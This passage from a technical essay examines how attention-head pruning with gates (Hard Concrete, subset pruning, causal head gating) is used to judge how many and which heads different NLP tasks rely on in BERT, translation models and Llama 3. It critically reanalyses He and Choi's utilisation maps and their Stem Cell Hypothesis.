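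The difference is easiest to see at $a_h=0$ and $\beta=1$. Step 2 then returns $u_h$ itself, and stretching spreads the draws evenly from −0.1 to 1.1. One twelfth of that range lies below 0 and one twelfth above 1. The gate is therefore open with probability 11/12, or about 0.92, but its mean is only 0.5 because its values are symmetric around that point. The table gives the same quantities for other parameters.

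| Gate parameter | Exactly 0 | Open (utilisation rate) | Exactly 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | under 0.01 | over 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | under 0.01 | 0.08 |
| −5 | 0.93 | 0.07 | under 0.01 | 0.01 |

The rate of 0.92 is the expected count of open gates, not the gate's mean value. On average, the gate lets through half of the head's output. Calling the rate a mean is an understandable slip, since both are expectations, but a reader who took 0.92 for the mean would picture a gate with parameter 3, which is fully open in about two draws out of three.

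Whether the finished model keeps a head with a middling rate depends on how its gate is fixed after training. Voita and colleagues set each gate to 0 or 1, whichever is more probable. The two are tied at parameter 0, so a gate with a rate below about 0.92 closes. Louizos and colleagues instead drop the noise and use $\min(1,\max(0,\sigma(a_h)(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma))$, which leaves a gate near parameter 0 about half open and deletes a head only when its rate is 0.5 or less (again with $\beta=1$). The rate also depends on the temperature. At 2/3, the parameters 0, −3 and −5 give rates of 0.83, 0.20 and 0.03, so rates from studies with different temperatures are not directly comparable.

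None of this matters much if the gates end up near the extremes, as they did in the translation models. Voita and colleagues report that almost every gate finished either nearly always closed or nearly always open, and they attribute this to the noise. But that isn't guaranteed. In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) applied Hard Concrete gates to single weights and noted that a weight can be zero in 10% of training draws and still be present in the finished model. On an image classifier, hundreds of runs either removed nothing or reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing, although the same method worked well on a translation transformer at low and moderate levels of pruning. A utilisation map with many middling rates therefore needs more caution than one with rates near 0 and 1.

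### What survived in a translation model

Voita and colleagues trained models to translate English into Russian, German and French. Each model's encoder had six layers with eight heads per layer. Before pruning, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a predicted word's score back through the network, to estimate how much each head contributed to the prediction. In each layer a few heads contributed far more than the rest. They looked at what these heads attend to and found three roles.

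A head is positional if its largest attention weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, this is the position just before or just after the current token.

Syntactic heads link words in a grammatical relation. The study checked four relations (subject, direct object, adjectival modifier and adverbial modifier) in each direction against the output of an automatic parser. Objects often stand at a typical distance from their verbs, so a head could score well just by attending to the word at that distance. A head therefore counts as syntactic only if its accuracy is at least 10% above that of always choosing the relation's most common relative position. In the English-Russian model trained on WMT, a standard collection of translated text, the best head for finding a verb's object was right 78% of the time, against 41% for the baseline. For finding a verb's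 adverbial modifier, the best head was right 48% of the time, against 46%, so the evidence for syntactic heads is much stronger for some relations than others.

The rare-word head attends to the least frequent tokens in a sentence. Every model had one, always in the first layer, where it was by far the most important head. No threshold defines this role. Among sentences with at least one token outside the 500 most common, the head in a model trained on subtitles attended to the rarest token in 66% and to one of the two rarest in 83%. In the WMT models, it attended to one of the two rarest in over half of these sentences.

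To prune the English-Russian models, the team started from trained models, added gates to the 48 encoder heads and continued training at different values of $\lambda$. They let the encoder's weights adapt but froze the decoder. Otherwise, as the gate closed on an encoder head that finds the object of each verb, the decoder's own heads might learn to find it instead. Translation would stay good and the encoder head would look dispensable, although the model still needed what it did. Freezing the decoder prevents this, but other parts of the encoder can still take over the head's work. A parser used as the encoder's output layer could also take it over if the parser keeps training while heads are being pruned.

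The WMT model lost only 0.15 BLEU with 10 of its 48 encoder heads left, and the subtitles model lost 0.25 BLEU with 4 left. Since the encoder has six layers, at least two layers in the subtitles model had no heads and no longer moved information between tokens. Michel and colleagues' translation model got worse after far less pruning, but they also cut heads in the decoder and did not retrain.

The subtitles model still performed every function the team had identified when it had 17 encoder heads, with about two thirds pruned. Voita and colleagues conclude that specialised heads are the last to go. Under heavier pruning, though, functions drifted to other heads, and positional heads began to track syntactic relations as well. Since the team classified the surviving heads by what they did after pruning, the result is firmer for functions than for individual heads. (A head in a pruned model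 may be doing a job it did not have in the full one, which complicates any interpretation of masks.)

They also put gates on all 144 heads, including the decoder's. They could remove more than half of the heads and lose at most 0.25 BLEU. The gates on encoder heads closed first, and those on the heads that connect the decoder to the encoder mostly stayed open longest.

Finally, they trained new models from random weights with the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned models, and these did worse than the pruned ones. On WMT, where the full model scored 29.6, a model pruned to 26 heads scored 28.90 and one trained from scratch with the same layout scored 28.41. On subtitles, the gap was 0.43 with 28 heads and almost nothing with 104. Gale and colleagues had found the same for networks pruned weight by weight. The surviving heads evidently depend on what they learned while the others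 were present. The number of heads left after pruning therefore estimates how many the model needs once it has learned the task, though it may need more to learn it.

### Pruning after training or during it

He and Choi compared static pruning, which begins after fine-tuning, with dynamic pruning, which trains the gates during fine-tuning. Dynamic pruning generally kept fewer heads, though the two methods kept nearly the same number for constituency parsing. One possible reason is that a model pruned from the start of fine-tuning never comes to rely on heads whose gates close early. The share of heads a task keeps therefore depends partly on when pruning begins.

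In early translation experiments, Voita and colleagues found that pruning a trained model gave scores 0.2 to 0.6 BLEU higher than training from random weights with the penalty applied from the start. Dynamic pruning of BERT starts from heads that pre-training has already shaped, so the same comparison may give a different result for BERT.

Whether the weights can change during pruning seems to matter more than when pruning happens. In *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021) compared several methods for pruning BERT-base on MNLI. Two methods prune a fine-tuned model without changing its weights, while the others train weights and gates together during fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy on MNLI, where guessing gives about 33%.

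| Heads left | Gradient score, weights frozen | Subset pruning, weights frozen | Hard Concrete gates, weights free | Subset pruning, weights free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 84.19 | 82.64 | 84.39 | 83.95 |
| 72 | 82.47 | 82.95 | 83.93 | 83.48 |
| 48 | 79.26 | 79.10 | 83.24 | 83.22 |
| 24 | 47.54 | 70.72 | 81.02 | 81.54 |
| 12 | 40.59 | 56.29 | 76.91 | 79.74 |

Subset pruning, the paper's own method for learning the gates, scored 71% with 24 heads left when the weights were frozen and 82% when they were free. With 12 heads left, the gap was 23 points. With free weights, subset pruning and pruning by gradient score differed by less than a point until very few heads remained. With frozen weights, subset pruning was clearly better only under heavy pruning, and it was worse with 108 heads left.

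Free weights are plainly better for compression, but their scores are harder to interpret as evidence of which heads a trained model uses. The model that reaches 81.54% with 24 heads has weights that adapted to having only 24, so its mask shows that those heads can be enough, not that the fully trained model relied on them. Freezing the weights tests the original model, but accuracy is much lower.

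### A penalty or a fixed number

With Hard Concrete gates, a researcher sets the penalty weight $\lambda$ and finds out afterwards how many heads remain. Li, Cotterell and Sachan found this number hard to control, as it sometimes rose when they increased $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number from 30 to 11, and even the smallest values kept no more than 117 of the 144 heads. They had to add or remove a few heads by hand to fill in the table above.

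This sensitivity matters for comparing tasks because training weighs $\lambda$ against the task loss, and losses differ in scale between, say, a tagger and a parser. The same $\lambda$ can therefore be a strong penalty for one task and a weak one for another. He and Choi's list of hyper-parameters omits the penalty strength, so readers cannot check how it affected the number of heads each task kept.

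Subset pruning fixes the number in advance. The researcher chooses $K$, and every head has a trainable weight $w_h$. At each step the method adds random noise (from a Gumbel distribution) to the weights, giving $r_h=w_h+n_h$. Keeping the $K$ largest values would then amount to drawing $K$ heads without replacement, with heavier heads more likely to come up. A hard choice of the largest has no slope, so the method makes $K$ soft choices in a row:

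$$g_h^{(k)}=\frac{\exp(r_h^{(k)}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(r_{j}^{(k)}/\tau)},\qquad r_h^{(k+1)}=r_h^{(k)}+\log\!\big(1-g_h^{(k)}\big),\qquad g_h=\sum_{k=1}^{K}g_h^{(k)}$$

starting from $r_h^{(1)}=r_h$. The second formula lowers the value of a head that an earlier round has already chosen. A head chosen outright, with $g_h^{(k)}=1$, drops to minus infinity and cannot come up again. Each round hands out a total of 1, so the gates always add up to $K$.

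For example, three heads might have noisy values of 2, 1 and 0, with $K=2$. At a temperature $\tau$ of 1, the first round gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and the second gives 0.45, 0.38 and 0.17, which add up to gates of 1.12, 0.62 and 0.26. These gates still blend all three heads, and one exceeds 1. At $\tau=0.25$ the gates are 0.98, 1.00 and 0.02, which nearly amounts to choosing only the top two heads.

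Training therefore starts with a high temperature $\tau$ and gradually lowers it. For BERT, $\tau$ fell from 1,000 to almost zero over 25,000 steps. With $K=12$, the chosen set of heads stopped changing after about 14,000 steps, and the remaining steps fine-tuned the model with that set. When $\tau$ was not lowered, the set never stabilised. With $K=108$, the set kept changing until the end of training, although about 92% of the heads stayed the same after step 17,000. When most heads can be kept, exactly which ones are kept seems partly arbitrary.

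For MNLI, the heads that lasted longest were mostly in layers 3 to 7, and layers 10 to 12 lost theirs first. Such patterns are easier to compare between tasks when $K$ is the same for every task, because differences in list length then can't affect the overlap. But a fixed $K$ hides any real difference in how many heads the tasks need.

### Gates on a frozen language model

Most of this work used BERT or translation models with at most 144 heads. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) applied gates to four versions of Llama 3, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They froze the model's weights and trained only one number per head, which takes minutes. Each gate is a deterministic multiplier between 0 and 1, fitted so that the model assigns a high probability to the target text.

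With the weights frozen, a single fit is ambiguous. If a head makes no difference to the task, the loss has no slope for its gate, which may stay near 1 just like the gate of an essential head. A penalty on open gates only moves the ambiguity to the other end, because a closed gate may then belong to an idle head or to a harmful one. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates twice, with opposite pressures. The objective for the matrix of gates $G$ is

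$$\mathcal{L}(G)=-\sum_{(x,y)}\log P(y\mid x;G)-\lambda\sum_{l,h}\sigma^{-1}(G_{l,h})$$

where $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the squashing function, clipped to keep the pressure small. They first train with $\lambda=0$. From that common starting point, one run with $\lambda>0$ pushes gates open and gives $G^+$, and another with $\lambda<0$ pushes them closed and gives $G^-$. Only gates that matter to the task resist.

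| Role of the head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating: the task needs it | high | high | $G^-$ |
| Interfering: the task goes better without it | low | low | $1-G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^+(1-G^-)$ |

A head with $G^+=0.95$ and $G^-=0.05$, for example, scores 0.90 for irrelevance and 0.05 for each of the other roles.

The team fitted gates for grammar, commonsense and mathematics tasks, with ten random seeds for each model and task. At a cut-off of 0.5, about 26% of heads were facilitating for grammar, 27% for commonsense and 53% for mathematics, and most of the rest were irrelevant. As a check, the team switched heads off in order of score. Removing facilitating heads lowered the probability of the right text, removing irrelevant heads hardly changed it, and removing interfering heads raised it until no interfering heads were left.

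But the lists of facilitating heads changed from seed to seed. For grammar, between 68% and 73% of a model's heads were facilitating in at least one of the ten runs, but only 0.7% to 1.5% were in all ten. If every run had found the same heads, both figures would have been about 26%. If every run had picked 26% of the heads at random, about 95% would have been picked at least once and almost none in every run. The results are closer to the random case, although some of the variation may come from heads with scores near the cut-off. The lists for mathematics were more consistent, with 18% to 38% of heads facilitating in every run and 74% to 81% in at least one.

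Nam and colleagues infer that these models contain many different sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. The weights were frozen, so adaptation during pruning cannot explain the turnover. This is a serious problem for comparing two tasks with one mask each, because two masks for the same task may differ almost as much as masks for different tasks. Repeated runs on each task would show how far the difference between tasks exceeds the difference between runs.

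The study also includes a more direct way to separate two tasks, which trains one set of gates to preserve performance on one of them and destroy it on the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}(G)=\mathcal{L}(G;\text{retain})-\mathcal{L}(G;\text{forget})$$

The team used six simple word tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or its plural, in two prompt formats. One format gave ten worked examples and left the model to infer the task, while the other stated the task and gave one example. They trained the gates on five of the tasks to preserve the model's ability to do them in one format and remove it in the other, then tested the gates on the sixth.

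Gates trained without the plurals task carried over to it. When they were trained to keep the ten-example format, accuracy on plurals fell from 98% to 92% on prompts with examples and from 98% to 0% on prompts with instructions. Some heads must therefore be necessary for following the instruction but barely needed for inferring the task from examples. Gates trained to keep the instruction format separated the two formats poorly. Accuracy with examples fell to 0%, but accuracy with instructions also fell, from 98% to 21%. Across the six tasks, performance in the retained format held up in four cases for examples and three for instructions. The gates are optimised to separate the two formats as well as possible, so even a clean result shows only that some set of heads can separate them. It doesn't show how many heads the formats share in normal use.

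## Reading how many heads each task keeps

The simplest measure of a mask is its size, the share of heads it keeps. He and Choi reported this share for BERT-base after dynamic pruning, which trains the gates during fine-tuning. They pruned once for each of their five tasks and once for all five together.

| Model | Share kept | Heads out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| POS | 40.5% | 58 |
| CON | 44.9% | 65 |
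| NER | 49.8% | 72 |
| DEP | 50.0% | 72 |
| SRL | 53.2% | 77 |
| Joint model, all five tasks | 50.7% | 73 |

He and Choi infer that harder tasks need more heads. The tasks at the two ends of the list fit this inference. Most English words have one usual word class, so a tagger that ignores context gets about nine words in ten right. To label Maria as the seller, a model has to connect her name to the verb.

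### Do harder tasks need more heads?

The middle of the list is less convincing, because there is no prior ranking of the tasks by difficulty. CON keeps seven fewer heads than NER, though building a tree of nested phrases is not obviously easier than spotting names. Using the number of labels to measure difficulty doesn't explain the order well either. Across the five tasks, the rank correlation between labels and heads kept is only 0.3, and POS keeps the fewest heads despite having 49 labels, more than any task except SRL.

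Some gaps are also small. NER and DEP differ by less than one head. SRL's share is 3.2 percentage points higher than DEP's, but it has a spread of ±4.07 points, or about six heads.

The SRL figure may be wrong. He and Choi's table lists 53.24 ± 4.07 both for SRL under dynamic pruning and for POS under static pruning, which starts after fine-tuning. Two averages and their spreads are unlikely to match to two decimal places by chance, so one of the entries is probably a copying error.

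In the table as printed, the choice between static and dynamic pruning affects the number of heads kept more than the choice of task does. With the same encoder, SRL keeps 119 heads (82.4%) under static pruning and 77 under dynamic pruning. That difference of 42 heads is more than twice the 18-head gap between SRL and POS under dynamic pruning. Static pruning also reverses the order of POS and CON, because POS rises to 53.2% while CON stays at about 45%.

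The results for the other encoders in the appendix are even harder to reconcile with an explanation based on task difficulty. RoBERTa is a version of BERT pre-trained for longer on more text, and ELECTRA was trained to detect words that another model had swapped in. SRL keeps 45.1% of heads in RoBERTa and 41.2% in ELECTRA, fewer than NER, DEP or CON in either model. The order of the tasks differs again in DeBERTa, which represents a word's position separately from its content.

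The share of heads a task keeps could still reflect difficulty if difficulty is relative to the encoder. For example, RoBERTa's pre-training may already gather what SRL needs into fewer heads. The share would then describe a pairing of task and encoder, so it couldn't rank the tasks themselves.

Two other studies found that the task they considered more complex used more heads. In the Llama 3 models that Nam and colleagues gated, mathematics relied on about twice as many heads as grammar or commonsense questions, which they attribute to its complexity. Each task's distribution of scores was nearly the same in all four models, unlike the order He and Choi found, which shifted. But the four models belong to one family, and at least one was trained to imitate a larger model.

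The mathematics task also has a different kind of output, a worked solution. This makes it broad as well as hard, because the open heads have to support reading English, reasoning in steps and writing formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The objective also sums log-probability over the whole target text. If training doesn't average this sum over tokens, a long solution counts for more against the same penalty than a one-word answer does, so more gates will stay open.

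Voita and colleagues call the WMT texts "more complex" than film subtitles, and their WMT translation model needed 10 encoder heads, while their subtitle model needed 4. However, the WMT model also lost less BLEU, so it was held to a stricter standard. It was also trained on less data, 2.5 million sentence pairs compared with 6 million for subtitles.

### What sets the number

A small calculation shows how much the penalty alone can do. Suppose a task's loss falls smoothly as the number of open heads $k$ rises:

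$$\mathcal{L}(k)=\mathcal{L}_{\min}+c\,e^{-k/20}$$

Here $c$ is the total loss that attention can remove. One more head lowers the loss by about $(c/20)\,e^{-k/20}$, and it is worth keeping as long as this exceeds the price of a head, $\lambda$. The two are equal at

$$k^*=20\,\ln\frac{c}{20\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=0.005$ and $c=2$, the model keeps 60 heads. Doubling the scale of the loss raises $c$ to 4, and the model then keeps 74. The share of heads kept rises from 42% to 51%, about the difference between POS and DEP in He and Choi's table, even though the task is the same. Halving $\lambda$ has the same effect.

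Losses differ in scale in practice. A dependency parser, for instance, usually trains on the sum of one loss for the links and another for their labels. He and Choi don't report their penalty strength, so nobody can work out how much of their order comes from loss scales.

The number of heads a task needs depends just as much on the accuracy a researcher is willing to lose. For the gated BERT that Li, Cotterell and Sachan tested on MNLI, 72 heads (50%) are enough if a loss of half a point from the 108-head score is acceptable, 48 (33%) if the limit is 1.2 points, and 24 (17%) if it is 3.4 points.

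Further training after pruning also changes how many heads a task appears to need. *Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) reports that small models with 32 heads averaged 81.95% accuracy. Cutting them to 10 heads lowered accuracy to 71.69%, and fine-tuning brought it back to 81.50%, so 10 heads look sufficient only after fine-tuning. Models that had 10 heads from the start scored 82.13%, so in this case the extra heads weren't needed for learning either, unlike in Voita and colleagues' translation models. The comparison covers only one task and one importance score.

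Training length matters because gates close gradually. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) trained gates on frozen language models for 1,000 steps. Each gate has a parameter that starts at 5, and the head switches off when the parameter falls to 0. Their optimiser moves the parameter by roughly 0.01 per step, so even a gate pushed towards closing at every step needs about 500 steps to close. If they had stopped at 400 steps, almost every head would have seemed necessary because its gate would still have been open.

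He and Choi trained for 30 epochs, or passes through the data. Each epoch contains 75,000 sentences for most of their tasks but 60,000 for NER. With equal batch sizes, the NER gates get a fifth fewer updates to close, which could inflate NER's share a little.

The random seed affects how good a mask of a given size is. In *Choosing the Number of Attention Heads*, models cut to 10 heads scored 71.69%, with a standard deviation of 7.04 points over ten seeds, compared with 0.37 after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the number of heads each model needed to reach 75% would also have varied widely from seed to seed.

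### Five tasks in 73 heads

In He and Choi's counts, the five single-task masks keep 58, 65, 72, 72 and 77 of the 144 heads. These shares add up to 238%, so the average head belongs to 2.4 of the five masks. That average would be the same whichever heads each mask kept, so it doesn't show how much the tasks' choices of heads overlap. The number of different heads the five tasks use between them depends on which heads each mask keeps.

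| Arrangement of the five masks | In at least one mask | In all five | In none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread as evenly as possible | 144 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent of one another | 138 | 3 | 6 |
| Nested, each inside the next larger one | 77 | 58 | 67 |

The middle row comes from multiplying the chances that each task drops a head:

$$1-(0.595\times0.551\times0.502\times0.500\times0.468)\approx0.96$$

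A joint model has to serve all five tasks, so if each task needed the heads in its own mask and the masks were independent, the joint model should keep about 138 heads. It keeps 73, close to the number expected if the masks were nested. The obvious explanation is that the tasks use largely the same heads. The result doesn't depend on the doubtful SRL entry, since the other four masks alone would cover 132 heads if they were independent. In RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa, too, the joint model keeps no more heads than the single-task model for NER.

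However, the masks could overlap more than independence predicts simply because all five models start from the same pre-trained BERT, in which some layers may lose heads whatever the task. Suppose every task keeps 80% of the heads in six layers and 20% in the other six, chosen at random within each layer. Each mask then keeps half the heads, but the five together cover only about 120 different heads, compared with 139 or 140 if each task kept a random half of the heads in every layer.

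A more serious problem is that the joint model's 73 heads are too few to include every head in the single-task masks. Even if the five masks were perfectly nested, their union would have 77 heads, the size of the largest mask (SRL). The gap of four is within the spread of the SRL figure, and it disappears if that figure is a misprint. Taken at face value, however, it means that the joint model dropped heads that the SRL model had kept, so the single-task masks must include some heads that the task can do without.

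The counts could arise even if the tasks share no heads, provided that single-task runs leave enough idle heads open. For example, each of the five tasks might need 14 heads that no other task needs, and each single-task run might also leave 58 idle heads open. Every single-task mask would then have 72 heads. A joint run that closed nearly all the idle heads would keep the 70 that the tasks need plus three more, or 73 in total. The joint run may well have had more opportunity to close idle heads. If one of its epochs covers all five datasets, it makes about five times as many updates as a single-task run.

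The joint penalty may also remove heads that only one task needs. Each task supplies about a fifth of the joint training steps, so if the penalty has its full weight at every step, a head survives only if its average benefit across the tasks exceeds the penalty. Suppose the penalty is 0.02 per head. A head that lowers the SRL loss by 0.05 and does nothing for the other tasks survives in the SRL model, but its average benefit in the joint model is only 0.01, so it is pruned. A head that lowers all five losses by 0.03 survives in both models. He and Choi rescale the losses, which could weaken or strengthen this effect, but in principle joint pruning favours heads that several tasks use. A small joint mask might then consist mostly of shared heads because the penalty removed the specialised ones.

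Such discarding should lower accuracy. He and Choi found that joint training on these five tasks did worse than training a separate model for each, although this could have other causes, such as interference between tasks. Either way, the joint model's 73 heads did not do everything that the heads kept by the five separate masks did. The counts make extensive sharing plausible, but establishing it requires comparing the lists of heads.

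### One head per feature

A theoretical model gives a reason why a task should need a particular number of heads. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) studied a single attention layer on artificial data simple enough that the layer's training can be analysed mathematically. Each text is a list of token vectors made of random noise, and one token, at a random position, also carries a signal $\hat k=\sum_f\theta_f k_f^*$. The $F$ directions $k_f^*$ are the hidden features, which are the same in every text, while the weights $\theta_f$ change from text to text.

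The task is to return the vector of the token with the signal. Each of the $H$ heads has one learned vector $k_h$, which it compares with every token, and the layer averages the heads' outputs:

$$\hat y(X)=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{softmax}(Xk_h)^\top X$$

In the simplest version, each text contains only one feature. A head whose vector points along feature 1 finds the right token when feature 1 is present and returns mostly noise otherwise, so the layer needs other heads for the other features. During training, the heads first move together towards the average signal, if there is one. They then separate and learn the remaining directions, from most to least variable.

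Sagitova and colleagues pruned trained layers with eight heads, removing one head at a time and rescaling the output of the rest. With $H$ heads and $F$ features, they could remove about $H-F$ heads before performance fell much, which left roughly one head per feature. With four features, for example, they could remove about four of the eight heads.

With the standard softmax, the surviving heads tended to learn mixtures, such as feature 1 plus feature 2 or feature 1 minus feature 2, rather than one feature each. They learned single features more cleanly when the team replaced the softmax with a version that normalises across all the heads and can effectively switch some of them off. So even in this simple setting, where the number of heads left can match the number of features, we can't tell from that number what any of the heads does.

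Applied to BERT, the rule would make the share kept a count of the features a task needs, and the joint model's 73 heads would imply that the five tasks draw on nearly the same features. Real encoders break most of the assumptions behind it:

- **One layer, with no residual path.** In BERT, later layers can reuse what an earlier head has found, because each layer adds to a running representation. One head may therefore save the work of several. Conversely, a feature that takes several steps to compute may need heads in several layers.
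- **Equal averaging and no output matrix.** Each BERT head has its own slice of the output matrix, so it can write different kinds of information in different directions. One head can then serve more than one feature.
- **A fixed query and one relevant token.** In the theoretical model, a head searches every text for the same thing. A BERT head computes a new query for each token, and in parsing nearly every word has some other word to find.

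Spare heads also affect the two models differently. In Sagitova and colleagues' model, a redundant head adds noise to the average, because the softmax forces it to attend to something. They point out that in related theoretical models, which learn a regression from examples in the input, redundant parts do no harm in the limit. BERT can learn to make a head's output small or to ignore it, so a spare head may not harm performance on the task. Whether it counts as kept then depends on the penalty and the length of training.

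### Comparing two shares

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro's experiment is a useful model because they used the same settings for both of their datasets. One was WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. The other was LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word is hard to guess without reading the whole passage. They trained the gates on

$$\max\big(0,\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{gated}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}}-\log r\big)+\lambda\sum_{l,h}\sigma(\alpha_{l,h})$$

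where $\alpha_{l,h}$ is the parameter of a head's gate and $r$ is the permitted ratio of the new perplexity to the old. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.) With $r=1$, the first term is zero as long as the gated model predicts at least as well as the original, and the penalty can close gates freely. Once the loss rises above the original, the first term pushes back.

| Model | Heads | Kept for WikiText | Kept for LAMBADA |
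|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 1,200 | 471 (39%) | 642 (54%) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 628 (61%) | 775 (76%) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 650 (63%) | 780 (76%) |

LAMBADA keeps more heads than WikiText in all three models, by 13 to 14 percentage points. That is better evidence of a real difference between tasks than He and Choi's order, which changes with the encoder. But the model matters even more than the task. For WikiText, the share of heads kept is 22 points higher in Pythia-2.8B than in GPT-2-XL. The counts also aren't minimums, because Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro chose the mask with the best perplexity ratio on any single batch of eight texts during training, even if a later mask had fewer heads.

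The size of a mask also does not show how good it is. GPT-2-XL with the 471 heads selected for WikiText had a perplexity of 9.16, better than the full model's 10.08. With 471 heads chosen at random, its perplexity averaged 146.82.

Another approach is to fix the number of heads and compare scores across tasks. *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (2026) did this with a large version of RoBERTa, pruning after fine-tuning. With half the heads removed, the best method still scored 89.6% on SST-2, while every method fell to about chance on RTE, a small collection of entailment questions. These results depend on the pruning method too. On the paraphrase task MRPC, one method kept an F1 score of 81.4 at the same pruning level, while three others collapsed. Testing only those three would have suggested that MRPC requires more than half the heads.

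Shares of heads kept are comparable only if they come from the same encoder and pruning method, with the same number of updates and the weights either frozen in both cases or trainable in both. It is better to try several values of $\lambda$ for each task than to use one throughout, then plot the score against the number of heads kept and read off where each curve crosses a common tolerance.

The tolerance needs a common scale across tasks. A tagger that ignores context already reaches 90% accuracy, so half a point is a large part of what context can add. On MNLI, half a point is a small part of the gap between guessing and a good score. Expressing the tolerance as a fraction of each task's gain over a model with every head switched off would account for this. Each task also needs several runs with different seeds. The 18-head difference between POS and SRL would be good evidence that the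 tasks differ if repeated runs on each task varied by three heads, but weak evidence if they varied by fifteen.

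## Comparing which heads different tasks keep

He and Choi compared their five tasks using utilisation maps, grids of layers by heads that show each head's utilisation rate. They concluded that the tasks rely on almost the same heads. Whether the maps support this conclusion depends on how much two maps of the same task differ and how similar two unrelated maps would look by chance.

### How the maps work

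He and Choi fine-tuned and pruned BERT three times for each task, with a different random seed each time. The three runs supply the red, green and blue values of one picture. If $z^{(r)}_{j,t}$ is the utilisation rate of head $j$ for task $t$ in run $r$, the colour of its cell is

$$(R,G,B)_{j,t}=255\times\big(1-z^{(1)}_{j,t},\;1-z^{(2)}_{j,t},\;1-z^{(3)}_{j,t}\big)$$

A head that every run uses fully is black, and a head that no run uses is white. If runs 1 and 2 use a head and run 3 doesn't, the cell is bright blue (0, 0, 255). Grey cells mean that the runs agree, and strongly coloured cells mean that they disagree. Dark cells make heads look somewhat more used than they are, since a gate with a rate of 0.92 looks nearly black but lets through only half of the head's output on average.

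A separate grey map averages all 15 single-task models, three for each of the five tasks:

$$H_j=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{r=1}^{3}\sum_{t=1}^{5}z^{(r)}_{j,t}$$

In BERT, all five tasks mostly use heads in layers 5 to 8. He and Choi take this as evidence that the middle layers supply information about word classes and meaning as well as syntax, contrary to two earlier studies of BERT's layers. They describe similar patterns in RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa, but give correlations between maps only for BERT.

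The grey map can hide specialisation. A head with an average of 0.2 might be fully open for one task and closed for the other four, or it might have a rate of 0.2 for all five. Only averages near 0 or 1 rule out large differences between tasks.

He and Choi call the joint model's map almost identical to this grey average. The correlations they report are more modest. The joint map correlates at between 0.67 (with NER) and 0.84 (with DEP) with the single-task maps, or 0.78 on average. Two single-task maps correlate at 0.80 on average, so the joint map is no closer to a task's map than another task's map is. They don't report the joint map's correlation with the grey average itself. If the five maps vary about equally from head to head, it works out at

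$$\frac{0.78}{\sqrt{(1+4\times0.80)/5}}\approx0.85$$

That is a close resemblance, but it leaves more than a quarter of the variation in the joint map unexplained.

### The Stem Cell Hypothesis

He and Choi explain their results with the Stem Cell Hypothesis, the idea that many tasks use some of the same heads in a transformer, but training can't fit those heads to several very different tasks at once. They compare these heads to stem cells, which can develop into many types of tissue but become only one when they specialise.

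The hypothesis combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that common heads exist, which utilisation maps can test because they show which heads each task keeps. The second is that these heads can't be trained jointly for very different tasks. Maps can't test this because they don't show whether training on two tasks pushes a shared head's weights in different directions.

He and Choi connect the claims by arguing that each head can represent only a limited amount of information, so tasks that need the same heads should do worse when they share them. But this follows only if the tasks need a head to represent different information. In "Maria sold the car in March", a head that links "sold" to "car" helps a dependency parser find the direct object and a semantic role labeller find the thing sold. Training on either task could improve that head for both. The tasks could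 therefore rely on the same heads without this causing the poor results of joint training. Finding the cause would require experiments on training.

The hypothesis requires only that many tasks share some heads, and each task can still have others of its own. He and Choi's summary makes a stronger claim, that all five tasks rely on "almost the same set of attention heads." The correlations support the weaker claim better.

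### Differences between tasks and between runs

To check that the maps are repeatable, He and Choi used linear regression to predict the 144 utilisation rates in a task's third run from those in its first two. The adjusted R-squared ranges from 0.73 for NER to 0.90 for DEP. It measures the share of the variation in the third run that the first two account for, with a small correction for the number of predictors.

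For pairs of tasks, they averaged each task's three runs and computed the ordinary correlation between the averages. Squaring this correlation gives a share of variation that can be compared with repeatability. DEP and SRL correlate at 0.912, which squares to 0.83, about as high as SRL's own repeatability of 0.81. By this comparison, the DEP and SRL maps hardly differ more than reruns of SRL do. POS and SRL correlate at 0.733, which squares to 0.54, well below the repeatability of either task (0.76 and 0.81), so some of the difference between them must come from the tasks.

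The R-squared for repeatability and the squared correlation between tasks are only roughly comparable. The R-squared measures how well weights fitted to the data predict a single noisy run. The correlation compares two averages, and averaging three runs removes much of the noise. Two tasks with identical underlying maps should therefore have a squared correlation above their repeatability, so tasks whose squared correlation only equals their repeatability may really differ.

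A rough correction is possible if any two runs of the same task correlate at the same level, $\rho$. Then predicting one run from the other two gives

$$R^2=\frac{2\rho^2}{1+\rho}$$

and two independent three-run averages for that task would correlate at

$$\frac{3\rho}{1+2\rho}$$

For SRL, an R-squared of 0.81 implies a $\rho$ of 0.87, so two such averages should correlate at 0.95. For DEP, two such averages should correlate at 0.98. If the two tasks had the same underlying map, the SRL average and the DEP average should correlate at about $\sqrt{0.95\times0.98}\approx0.96$. The last column of the table gives this expected correlation for several pairs of tasks.

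| Pair | Correlation | Squared | Repeatability of each | Correlation expected if only runs differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEP and SRL | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.90, 0.81 | 0.96 |
| DEP and CON | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.90, 0.84 | 0.97 |
| POS and CON | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.95 |
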